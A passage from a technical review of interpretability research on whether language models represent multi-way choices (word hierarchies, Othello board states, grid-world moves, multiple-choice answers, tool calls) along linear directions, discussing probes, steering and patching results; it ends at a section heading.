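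This answers the objection about the meaning of the categories, but not the objection about the simplex. Park replies that the theory predicts not only corners but also that words concentrate at them, though he grants that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. Distance from the centre is a better measure than shape. If 100 word vectors of length 1 are mutually perpendicular, their average has a length of only 0.1. If every pair has a cosine of 0.1 instead, the average has a length of 0.33. This could be why the reader's random groups were closer to the centre than the animals.

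The same check would not work on the output rows of fifteen tool names, because each tool has only one name, which leaves no other words to hold out. A test has to use hidden states from many requests per tool, estimating each tool's vector from some requests and then measuring where the others fall. Park and colleagues' whitening doesn't extend to those states, because it relies on the link between hidden states and output rows in the last layer. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers open.

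### Co-occurrence as the source

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the arrangement of nouns from how often words appear near each other in text, so the arrangement may have little to do with how a language model works. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism".

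Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, is well suited to testing this idea because its vectors depend only on such statistics. They come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are approximately $\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each word. Nava and Wyart assume that each entry is positive, depends only on the distance between the two words in the hierarchy, and falls as that distance grows. For a regular binary tree, they prove that the first eigenvector varies only with depth. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, one that splits the two main branches has the largest eigenvalue, and those that make finer splits have smaller ones.

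In one example tree, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The entries fitted for this example shrink by a factor of 3.4 with each step in the tree. At that rate, the split between plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of the split between birds and fish. A method that keeps only a few dimensions would therefore separate broad classes before narrow ones.

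Nava and Wyart report that the predicted pattern appears in word2vec for many fifteen-word trees from WordNet and extends well to Gemma's output rows. Word2vec has no layers that could reason with a hierarchy, so the pattern doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart think the near-perpendicular angles come from word statistics, though they don't dispute that the geometry is real.

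Tool names such as "calendar" and "email" also occur in similar texts, so their output rows may be close together regardless of how the model chooses between the two tools. Finding that tool names form sensible groups in the output layer therefore doesn't by itself show that those groups affect the choice.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for hierarchies before the last layer and included names of more than one token. They studied places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using only facts each model had already learned.

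Their method approximates the model's computation with a linear map from child to parent. To get this map, they estimate how small changes to the hidden state at "Osaka" in a prompt such as "Osaka is part of" affect the representation of "Japan" in a later layer, and average the result over many examples. Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction at the child's position, and the method predicts the parent whose direction has the largest product with the child's hidden state. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

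They also tried to change the answer by subtracting the direction of the true parent from the hidden state at the child's name and adding the direction of another parent, at every layer. For comparison, they used a linear support vector machine, which is a kind of linear probe, and the average hidden state of each parent's children. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are as follows.

| Domain | Accuracy: map | Accuracy: linear probe | Accuracy: averages | Switched: map | Switched: linear probe | Switched: averages |
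|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 55% | 41% | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 29% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 47% | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Organizations | 93% | 72% | 35% | 57% | 35% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 44% | 57% | 28% | 18% |

This is stronger causal evidence than Park and colleagues had, because the intervention changes the hidden state at "Osaka" but the model gives its answer at a later token. The added vector therefore can't directly raise a name's score at that later token, and attention has to carry its effect forward.

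However, Sakata and colleagues counted a switch as successful if the new parent became more likely than the old one. A third parent could still have been more likely than both, so for a choice among many options these rates are upper limits on how often the model gave the intended answer. Steering with the averages also worked poorly, whereas for truth, steering with the difference of means had worked better than with logistic regression, so a method that works for two options may not be the best one for many.

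The map can also be accurate but give little control over a model's answers. On facts that all four models knew, it identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy in Qwen3 14B but switched only 12% of answers. In Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%. Even the better results concern facts a model has stored about an input, such as Osaka, rather than which of several actions it will take.

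### Subspaces and local regions

We can describe a category by an affine subspace, a flat space that need not pass through the origin, instead of by one vector per option. For fifteen tools, this could be the subspace through their mean hidden states, which has at most fourteen dimensions. A hidden state's position within the subspace would determine the tool, and moving the hidden state perpendicular to the subspace would not change the tool.

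Park and colleagues derive a version of this for the output layer. If their feature vectors exist, all words for one option have the same projection onto the space spanned by the differences between options. Moving a hidden state within that space changes the category without changing any separable or subordinate concept. This description doesn't depend on right angles or equal distances, so the objection about random simplices doesn't apply. Its substantive claim is that one subspace works for every request.

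The alternative is to divide the hidden states into local regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions. Requests about work might form one region and requests about travel another. The vector that separates the calendar from the email tool could then differ between them, even if the model represents the choice linearly within each. The two descriptions predict different results:

| Test | One affine subspace | Local regions |
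|---|---|---|
| Fit the directions on work requests, then steer travel requests | About as effective as on work requests | Much less effective |
| Replace only the component in the fitted subspace | Switches the tool for any request | Switches it only within the region used for fitting |
| Move halfway between two requests for different tools | Splits the probability between the two | May lead to a third tool if the requests come from different regions |
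| Count the dimensions needed for fifteen tools in ten kinds of request | At most 14 | Up to 140 |

The test in the third row is less reliable than the first two because it assumes that the layers after the intervention act roughly linearly on the subspace.

Sakata and colleagues found that a hierarchy occupies about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in a model's hidden states. The subspace differed between domains, although the hierarchies inside the subspaces had similar shapes. These separate subspaces are consistent with local regions but don't rule out the other description, because the options also differed between domains. The parents of places are countries and continents, while those of people are professions, and unrelated categories could have separate subspaces under either description. Deciding between the two requires comparing the same options across different kinds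 of request, which is possible with a fixed set of fifteen tools.

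## Board states and moves in Othello and grid worlds

An early test of whether models linearly store features with more than two values used a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, where each square has three possible states. Researchers first concluded that the model did not store these states linearly, but relabeling them reversed that conclusion. There is much less evidence on whether models also represent a choice between moves linearly.

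### A model trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with hidden states of 512 numbers to predict the next move in Othello. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of moves such as C5, without the rules or any description of the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

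They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but still about 25% of the time on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

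They also showed that the model used this representation of the board to predict moves. They adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the non-linear probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) from 2.68 to 0.12.

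### Mine and yours instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. On black's turn, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours", and the labels swap on white's turn.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, earliest layer tested | Accuracy, best layer |
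|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The first move of a game shows how the two sets of labels differ. Black has discs on D4 and E5, and white has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5.

| Square | Colour before | Relative label before | Colour after | Relative label after |
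|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | Black | Mine | Black | Yours |
| E4 | White | Yours | White | Mine |
| D5 | White | Yours | Black | Yours |
| C5 | Empty | Empty | Black | Yours |

The discs on D4 and E4 keep their colours but change their relative labels, because it is now white's turn. The disc on D5 changes colour but remains "yours".

To recover a disc's colour from its relative label, one also has to know whose turn it is. Let $r$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $rt = 1$ and white when $rt = -1$. Suppose the hidden state stores $r$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour then computes $ar + bt + d$, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

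| Disc | $r$ | $t$ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | +1 | $a + b + d > 0$ |
| Black | −1 | −1 | $-a - b + d > 0$ |
| White | +1 | −1 | $a - b + d < 0$ |
| White | −1 | +1 | $-a + b + d < 0$ |

Adding the first two requirements gives $d > 0$, while adding the last two gives $d < 0$, so no linear probe can satisfy all four. A non-linear probe can, because $rt = |r + t| - 1$ and two hidden units can compute an absolute value. So the good results of Li and colleagues' non-linear probes are consistent with a linear representation of the relative labels.

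The 75% accuracy of the linear colour probe also makes sense. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that detected every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time.

Negation affects truth in a similar way, since whether "Paris is not in France" is true depends jointly on the word "not" and on whether Paris is in France. But Bürger and colleagues found that language models also have a direction for the product of truth and polarity, whereas the Othello model seems to have none for the product of $r$ and $t$.

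*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same improvement from relative labels and gives a reason for it. To decide whether a move is legal, a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. Relative labels therefore let the model use one rule for both players instead of separate rules for black and white.

Nanda and colleagues then used the probe's vectors to steer the model. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" vector for that square to the hidden states at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as Li and colleagues' gradient method did. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Each square has three possible states rather than two, so a square moved out of one state could end up in either of the others, and the model's predicted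 moves matched the intended state. The intervention had to cover several layers to work.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains more than one circuit for predicting moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, yet steering the board state at these later positions still changed its predicted moves.

### Three states in two dimensions

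A linear probe distinguishes a square's three possible states using at most two dimensions, which are spanned by the differences between its score vectors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model also stored the state outside those dimensions. A probe read the states with 99.4% accuracy after the fifth layer. After the researchers removed the probe's two dimensions, a newly fitted probe reached only 33%. Always answering "empty" should do better than that for most squares, so the exact figure is hard to interpret, but the result shows no sign of the redundancy that Naowarat and colleagues found for professions in BERT.

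With 64 squares and three states, a full set of linear probes has 192 score vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these vectors share a common structure. Their probe first turns the hidden state into a matrix $B$ with a linear map, then scores state $c$ on square $s$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c,$$

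where $r_s$ is a vector for the square and $f_c$ is a vector for the state. All squares share the same three state vectors. This probe reached about 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. It needed at least two dimensions for the state vectors. One mainly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's.

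For any fixed $s$ and $c$, the score is still a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so the structure is consistent with the linear result. It also shows that the 192 directions are not independent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg could also change several squares at once, with almost no errors, by adding the squares' steering vectors. A set of tools might have a similar structure, with one vector for an operation such as "read" or "create" and another for the calendar or the inbox, but fitting fifteen directions separately would not reveal it.

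### How much freedom the labels allow

The Othello case shows that a linear probe may fail because of the labels the researcher chose. A language model might similarly represent a tool by its position in the list it was given rather than by its identity. If the list order changed between prompts, a linear probe for tool names could fail even though the model represented the position of its chosen tool linearly.

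The opposite danger is that researchers can always rescue the hypothesis if they may change the labels after every failure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In the extreme case, a researcher could pick any direction in the hidden states and define a feature by which side of a threshold along it a text falls on, which makes the feature linear by definition. Lee and colleagues, whose survey uses Othello to show how much depends on the choice of feature, therefore want researchers to choose the feature before the test.

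The relabelling in Othello used very little of this freedom. If a researcher may rename black, white and empty on white's turns, using the same renaming for every square, there are only six options, including no change. Swapping black and white gives the relative labels. Trying all six could not raise accuracy on new games from 75% to 99% by luck. If each square could have a different renaming, there would be $6^{64}$, or about $10^{50}$, options, and a good result would be much weaker evidence.

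The relative labels also come from the rules of the game, not from the hidden states, and they predict the effects of steering. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. For Othello, the floor could be the score of a prediction that uses only who placed each disc and ignores later captures. A probe would have to beat this floor to show that the model tracks which discs have changed sides.

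### From legal moves to a chosen move

The moves so far fully determine the state of the board, so the state is a property of the input, not a decision of the model. The model's output is closer to a choice, since it scores 60 possible moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers and checked how often the highest-scoring move was illegal. It was illegal in 21.5% of cases after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the last, compared with 85.6% for an untrained model. The rows of the output layer were therefore already useful as linear probes for legal moves in the middle layers.

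But this doesn't show how the model chooses among legal moves. It was trained on games of random moves, so the best prediction is to give every legal move equal probability. Studying a choice requires a model that must select one of several available options.

### Four moves in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map showing walls, a goal and the model's position. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

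They tried to decode the model's next ten moves from the hidden states of three tokens, once just before the written reasoning and once just after it. The labels were the moves the model actually made, not the best moves. Their decoder was a small transformer with one, two or four layers. It compressed each hidden state to 1,024 numbers, used attention to combine the three tokens, and predicted all ten moves at once. Only its last step was a linear classifier, so the decoder as a whole was not a linear probe.

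| Decoder | First move correct, before reasoning | First move correct, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Uniform random guess | 25% | 25% |

The hidden states therefore contained information about the next move before the model had written any reasoning, and more of it could be decoded afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the two-layer decoder did better on hidden states from before the reasoning than on those from after it, though it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from a broader plan towards the immediate move.

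A decoder with this much capacity might work out a route from information about the map instead of reading the model's decision. Arghal and colleagues argue against this because the four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. But they fitted the decoders on only 3,000 trajectories, so overfitting could also explain that result. They report no linear probe for the next move, so the results don't establish whether the model represents its choice among four moves along directions.

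Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. But the three tokens they decoded are formatting markers, and the model could wait to retrieve the move from its written reasoning until it needs to output it. The modest accuracy after reasoning therefore doesn't suggest that the model fails to represent its chosen move linearly. A linear probe at the position just before the move's name would be a better test.

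They did compare linear and non-linear probes for the map, and concluded that the model encodes it non-linearly. On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe identified the contents of a cell with 75.7% accuracy and a linear one with only 39.1%. However, the linear probe could not have read the map even if the model stored every cell linearly. Its input was the hidden state $h$ together with the cell's coordinates $x$ and $y$, so its score for cell type $k$ was

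$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + a_k x + b_k y + d_k.$$

The term $w_k \cdot h$ is the same for every cell in the grid, so the hidden state could raise the linear probe's score for "wall" in all cells but not in just one. The non-linear probe did not have this limit because it could combine the hidden state with the coordinates. The Othello studies gave each square its own weights, and a fair linear test of the grid would need to do the same. For the distance to the goal, which is one number per grid, the linear probe explained slightly more of the variation than the non-linear one.

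Arghal and colleagues found little causal evidence that any single layer determined the choice. They patched in hidden states from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and the best move was different. Patching one layer changed none of the model's 456 moves at any of the three layers they tried, with several sets of tokens, including those they had decoded. Patching all layers always changed the move. When only one layer is changed, later layers can still use information from other tokens about the original map or the reasoning based on it. So even accurate decoding from a single layer would not have shown that changing that layer changes the choice.

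### Valid actions in fine-tuned planners

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used linear probes on actions in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They trained Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by plane. They then stopped a plan partway, added each possible next action in turn, and averaged the hidden states over that action's tokens. Logistic regression on these averages classified each action as valid (allowed by the rules at that point) or invalid. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every valid action and nothing else, was close to 1 by the middle layers.

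This result is binary and concerns an action already in the text, so it is more like the truth of a statement than a choice among many options. One direction for "valid" would apply equally to picking up a block and to putting one down, so it would not distinguish the two when both are valid. Testing every candidate action this way also requires a separate run for each.

The models' output probabilities reflect more than whether an action is valid. Models trained on optimal plans almost always wrote valid plans. Yet they ranked all valid next actions above all invalid ones in only 9% of the block-stacking tests and 4% of the delivery tests, even though the probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly. For models trained on random valid actions, the figures were 80% and 82%. Optimal plans leave out valid but useless actions, so a model trained on them will probably give such actions a low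 probability, and its low ranking score need not be a failure. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so it remains unknown whether the planners use the validity direction to choose actions.

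## The answer and its letter in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are closer to tool choice than board positions are, because the model has to pick one of several listed options. But a model that answers with A, B, C or D has to determine both which option is right and which letter goes with it.

A model can be better at picking the right answer text than the right letter, or the reverse. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on four-option exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as chance, but was right 32% of the time when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. Only this largest model beat chance on an artificial task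 that required no knowledge, just finding the option that contained a given token.

### One question with its options permuted

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses simple questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The table shows two ways to permute the options.

| Version | Options as printed | Right letter | Right position | Right text |
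|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white (B) grey (C) black (D) brown | A | First | White |
| Letters shuffled | (C) white (A) grey (D) black (B) brown | C | First | White |
| Texts shuffled | (A) grey (B) black (C) white (D) brown | C | Third | White |

In ordinary prompts A always comes first and B second, so a four-way probe fitted on them could be reading either the letter or the position. Shuffling the letters separates the two. If the right answer is listed first but labelled C, a probe that reads the position still predicts the class it learned as A, while a probe that reads the letter predicts C. A random shuffle leaves the right answer with its usual letter a quarter of the time, so a probe that reads one of the two perfectly scores only 25% when judged by the other.

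Neither probe predicts the text of the answer. The options change from question to question, so "white" can't be one of a probe's four classes when the next question might offer four planets. In studies of this kind, a probe for the content of the answer usually predicts the position of the correct text.

### First the option, then the letter

Wong and colleagues fitted four-way probes to activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark and holding out 10% for testing. They probed the newline after the last option and the tokens of the answer prefix that follows, "Answer: (". The probes could decode the right option at the newline in the middle layers, but at the answer prefix only in later layers.

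They then shuffled the letters without refitting the probes. Accuracy scored by letter collapsed at the newline in every layer but approached 100% at the answer prefix in late layers. Accuracy scored by position stayed high at the newline in the middle layers and collapsed near the output. They conclude that the models first select an option and then look up its letter. The late result for letters is expected because the letter is the next token, but no letter follows the newline, so the result there is more informative.

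To test whether the models use this information, they ran a second prompt with a different right answer and replaced the component of its hidden state in the space spanned by the probe's four weight vectors with the same component from the original run. On their measure, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the original letter regained its full logit. The effect was negligible at the newline, even though the position was easy to decode there, and rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the letter, where it exceeded 1.

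One possible reason is that later layers collect information from each option separately. Wong and colleagues also fitted a binary probe at the newline after *each* option to detect whether that option was correct. Taking the option with the highest score turns this single direction into a four-way classifier. When fitted on science questions, the probe ranked the right colour first in every colour question across the middle-to-late layers. A choice among many options can therefore be spread over many tokens, with one direction that has the same meaning at each token. The paper describes the probe's label sometimes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model selects, so its results don't show whether the probe detects the model's evaluation of the options or its decision.

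Interventions on this direction did change the answer. They compared two ways of matching options between the runs, by text and by letter:

| Copied at the option newlines | Matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness component | Text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness component | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
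| Whole hidden state | Text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole hidden state | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

We should expect the same results in the first two rows whether the correctness signal is tied to the letter, as Wong and colleagues infer from them, or only marks an option as right. Matching by text copies the score of "white" onto "white", which is the right answer in both runs, so almost nothing changes. Matching by letter marks "grey" as right and "white" as wrong, and the model switches to the letter beside "grey".

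The third row suggests that the whole state contains more than whether the option is correct. When only the letters were swapped, copying the state after "white" from the original run restored the original letter, even though "white" had a different letter beside it in the new prompt. The state at the newline after an option therefore probably already contains that option's letter, in a form that later layers use.

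### A three-dimensional code for four options

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the lookup step in Chinchilla's attention heads. Attention heads copy information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and copies mostly from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. In the 70-billion-parameter model, some heads attended from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raised that letter's logit.

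Reducing these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions did not harm their performance on ordinary questions. The keys of the four letters formed a tetrahedron, and the query for each right answer pointed roughly towards the matching key. As with the noun categories, the shape itself is weak evidence. The finding that three dimensions were enough is more informative.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list", so other labels should work just as well. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the model did poorly at the task and these heads did not seem to contribute. The code was partly general and partly specific to the usual letters. Newer models may differ in this respect. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, the arrangement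 of hidden states at the letter tokens changed substantially in Qwen3-8B but mostly followed the order of the list in Llama-3.2-3B.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar shape in Llama-3 while studying how misleading text makes a model switch to a wrong option. Hidden states for the four answers overlapped before one attention head in layer 17. After it, they formed four clusters near the corners of a tetrahedron, and three dimensions held 84.5% of the variance. The head seems to copy the answer rather than compute it. Each option's tokens already carry one of four codes, and the head writes the code of whichever option it attends to. When persuasion succeeded, the state jumped from one corner to another. But with the usual labels A to D, the code could stand for either the letter or the position.

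### Order of mention

Lists without letters make it easier to study position alone. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one of the people eats. The paper proposes that, in some middle layer, the hidden state at the end of the question is

$$h \approx c + a_p,$$

where $c$ depends on the particular list, and $a_p$ depends only on whether the question concerns the first fact, the second, and so on. Switching the question from the first fact to the second should then add $a_2 - a_1$, whatever the names and foods. Reversing the two facts should reverse the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vector had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.93 with the change for new names, and a cosine of −0.82 to −0.93 with the vector for reversed facts.

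Zhou then averaged these changes over many lists of four facts and added them to questions about new lists. Adding $a_2 - a_1$ to a question about the first person should make the model answer with the second person's food, even though the vector has no information about that food. Across all twelve switches, Qwen gave exactly the intended answer 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended answer at most 0.01% of the time.

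The vectors encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In such lists, vectors chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, and vectors chosen by the order of names never did. In another test, Zhou added filler text so that a fact's order no longer matched its distance from the question. All three models followed the order much more often than the distance.

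The position code lasts for only part of the network. In Gemma, the vectors worked in 44.3% of cases at one layer and in none at the next. There, a hidden state copied from another list usually made the model begin with that list's answer, which suggests the state now contained the answer itself. The models in Wong and colleagues' study similarly switched from encoding an option's position to encoding its letter. However, Zhou's questions name the person, so the model has to look up a fact rather than judge which option is best.

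### Answers that recur across questions

A direction for "second in the list" can be reused across questions because every list has a second item. Most multiple-choice questions have options that appear nowhere else, so a direction for an answer's content, such as "Argentina", can be reused only if that answer recurs.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied 2,256 questions with 62 recurring answers, mostly without listing any options. One was "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" For each answer, Rana averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over all questions to which the model gave that answer, right or wrong. Rana then tested whether the hidden state for a question about a new person, town or film was closest to the average for the model's own answer, among up to 24 candidates, such as 24 countries. This is a kind of linear probe, since comparing distances to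 fixed points is equivalent to comparing linear scores.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this test identified 32% of answers at layer 14, 71% at layer 15, and up to 94% in later layers. The other three models had a similar jump within a single layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. With the answers shuffled among questions, the test succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time. Averages from questions on a single topic, such as people's citizenship, also worked on other topics, with 91% accuracy near the end of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the output directions of all the answers' names made almost no difference.

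On questions that the models had answered wrongly, Rana also added the average vector for the right answer minus the average vector for the answer given. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. Near the end of the network, it corrected 83% to 97%, while random vectors of the same length corrected 2% to 4%. Adding a vector so close to the output may simply make the model produce the answer's name. The success rate grew gradually after the jump, so an answer can be readable at a layer where changing it still has little effect.

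Rana counted a wrong answer as a near miss if the model chose the right option in at least three of four option orders when asked the same question as multiple choice. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the larger models, the right answer's average was also often the closest or second closest at the layer of the jump. Llama-3.2-1B may know fewer of the answers, but it may also have trouble matching answers to letters, as the smaller Chinchilla models did.

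### When the hidden state holds the right answer

The right option and the option the model chose may both be decodable, and the two can differ. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the chosen option, both from the hidden state at the end of the answer prefix. They presented each question with its options in several orders, so that neither probe could succeed by favouring one position. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of the probe for the right option.

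| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain (points) | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

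Park, Pyun and Jo take the gains to show that models often contain the right answer without giving it. But the probe learned from each benchmark's own training questions, so it could also have learned what kind of answer that benchmark counts as right. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the question. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe that learned to prefer that option would beat the model without finding any right answer hidden in it. The gain almost disappears on science questions, where that preference wouldn't help.

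They also changed the hidden state $h$ to a new state $h'$ so that the scores for the model's choice followed the scores for the right answer. Leaving out the probes' offsets, the new state satisfies

$$W_\text{pred}^\top h' = \alpha\, W_\text{know}^\top h,$$

where the columns of each $W$ are a probe's weight vectors, one per option, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Among all states that satisfy this equation, they took the one closest to $h$. Applied at six layers with $\alpha = 10$, the method raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen's rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe scored 80.1%.

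This is good evidence that the directions for the chosen option affect the choice, at least in Llama, but weaker evidence that Llama already encoded the correct answers, because the intervention feeds the output of a trained classifier back into the model. The directions also did more than raise the scores of the option symbols. Directions from TruthfulQA, whose options are numbered 1 to 4, improved agreement between the model and the probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, whose options are labelled A to C. However, most transfers between benchmarks worked poorly.

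### From four options to fifteen

Four options can't show whether a larger set would be evenly spread. The first two principal directions hold two thirds of the variance if four points form a regular tetrahedron, but would hold only 29% for eight evenly spread points. For lists of eight facts, Zhou found that they held 58% in Qwen, 84% in Gemma and 77% in Llama. The eight positions formed a chain with later items closer together. The distance between the last two was 0.44, 0.13 and 0.25 times the distance between the first two in the three models, respectively.

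Crowding makes it harder to reach the intended item. Suppose random variation along any direction has a standard deviation of a quarter of the distance between the first two positions. The chance of crossing the midpoint between those two is then 2.3%. For two positions only 0.13 times as far apart, it is about 40%. The success rates fell accordingly as Zhou lengthened the lists:

| Facts in the list | Possible switches | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
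|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 75.6% | 48.4% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 30 | 50.4% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 56 | 33.7% | 21.1% | 7.2% |

The top row is lower than before because these lists used different names and foods from the first four-fact test. Copying in the model's own hidden state for the intended question still worked well at every length, so the models could find the later facts, and the failure was in the averaged vector.

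Fifteen items would probably crowd a position code further, though none of these studies tested that many. A separate correctness score at each option would avoid this crowding because it needs only one direction, however long the list. Models may also rely less on position in long lists, since Zhou cites earlier work in which the position signal became noisy in the middle of such lists and models relied more on the items' names.

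Tools usually keep their names from one prompt to the next, so a model could have a reusable direction for each tool as well as for each place in the list. Researchers could tell the two kinds of direction apart by reordering the list. A direction for "second in the list" should then make the model call whichever tool is now second, while a direction for the calendar should still make it call the calendar.

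## The yes-or-no decision to call a tool

An assistant with fifteen tools has to decide whether to call any of them and, if so, which one. The prompt describes each tool, and the model can either answer directly or write a call in a fixed format. Other software then runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. In many models every call starts with a special token, so the first token of the reply shows whether the model has chosen to call a tool.

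Researchers have fitted probes to two labels. Necessity is whether the model would fail without the tool, and action is whether it calls the tool. Necessity depends on the model as well as the request, since a large model may be able to multiply two numbers that a small one can't. The two labels can differ for the same request, just as a model's chosen option can differ from the correct one in a multiple-choice question.

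### Predicting which tasks need a tool

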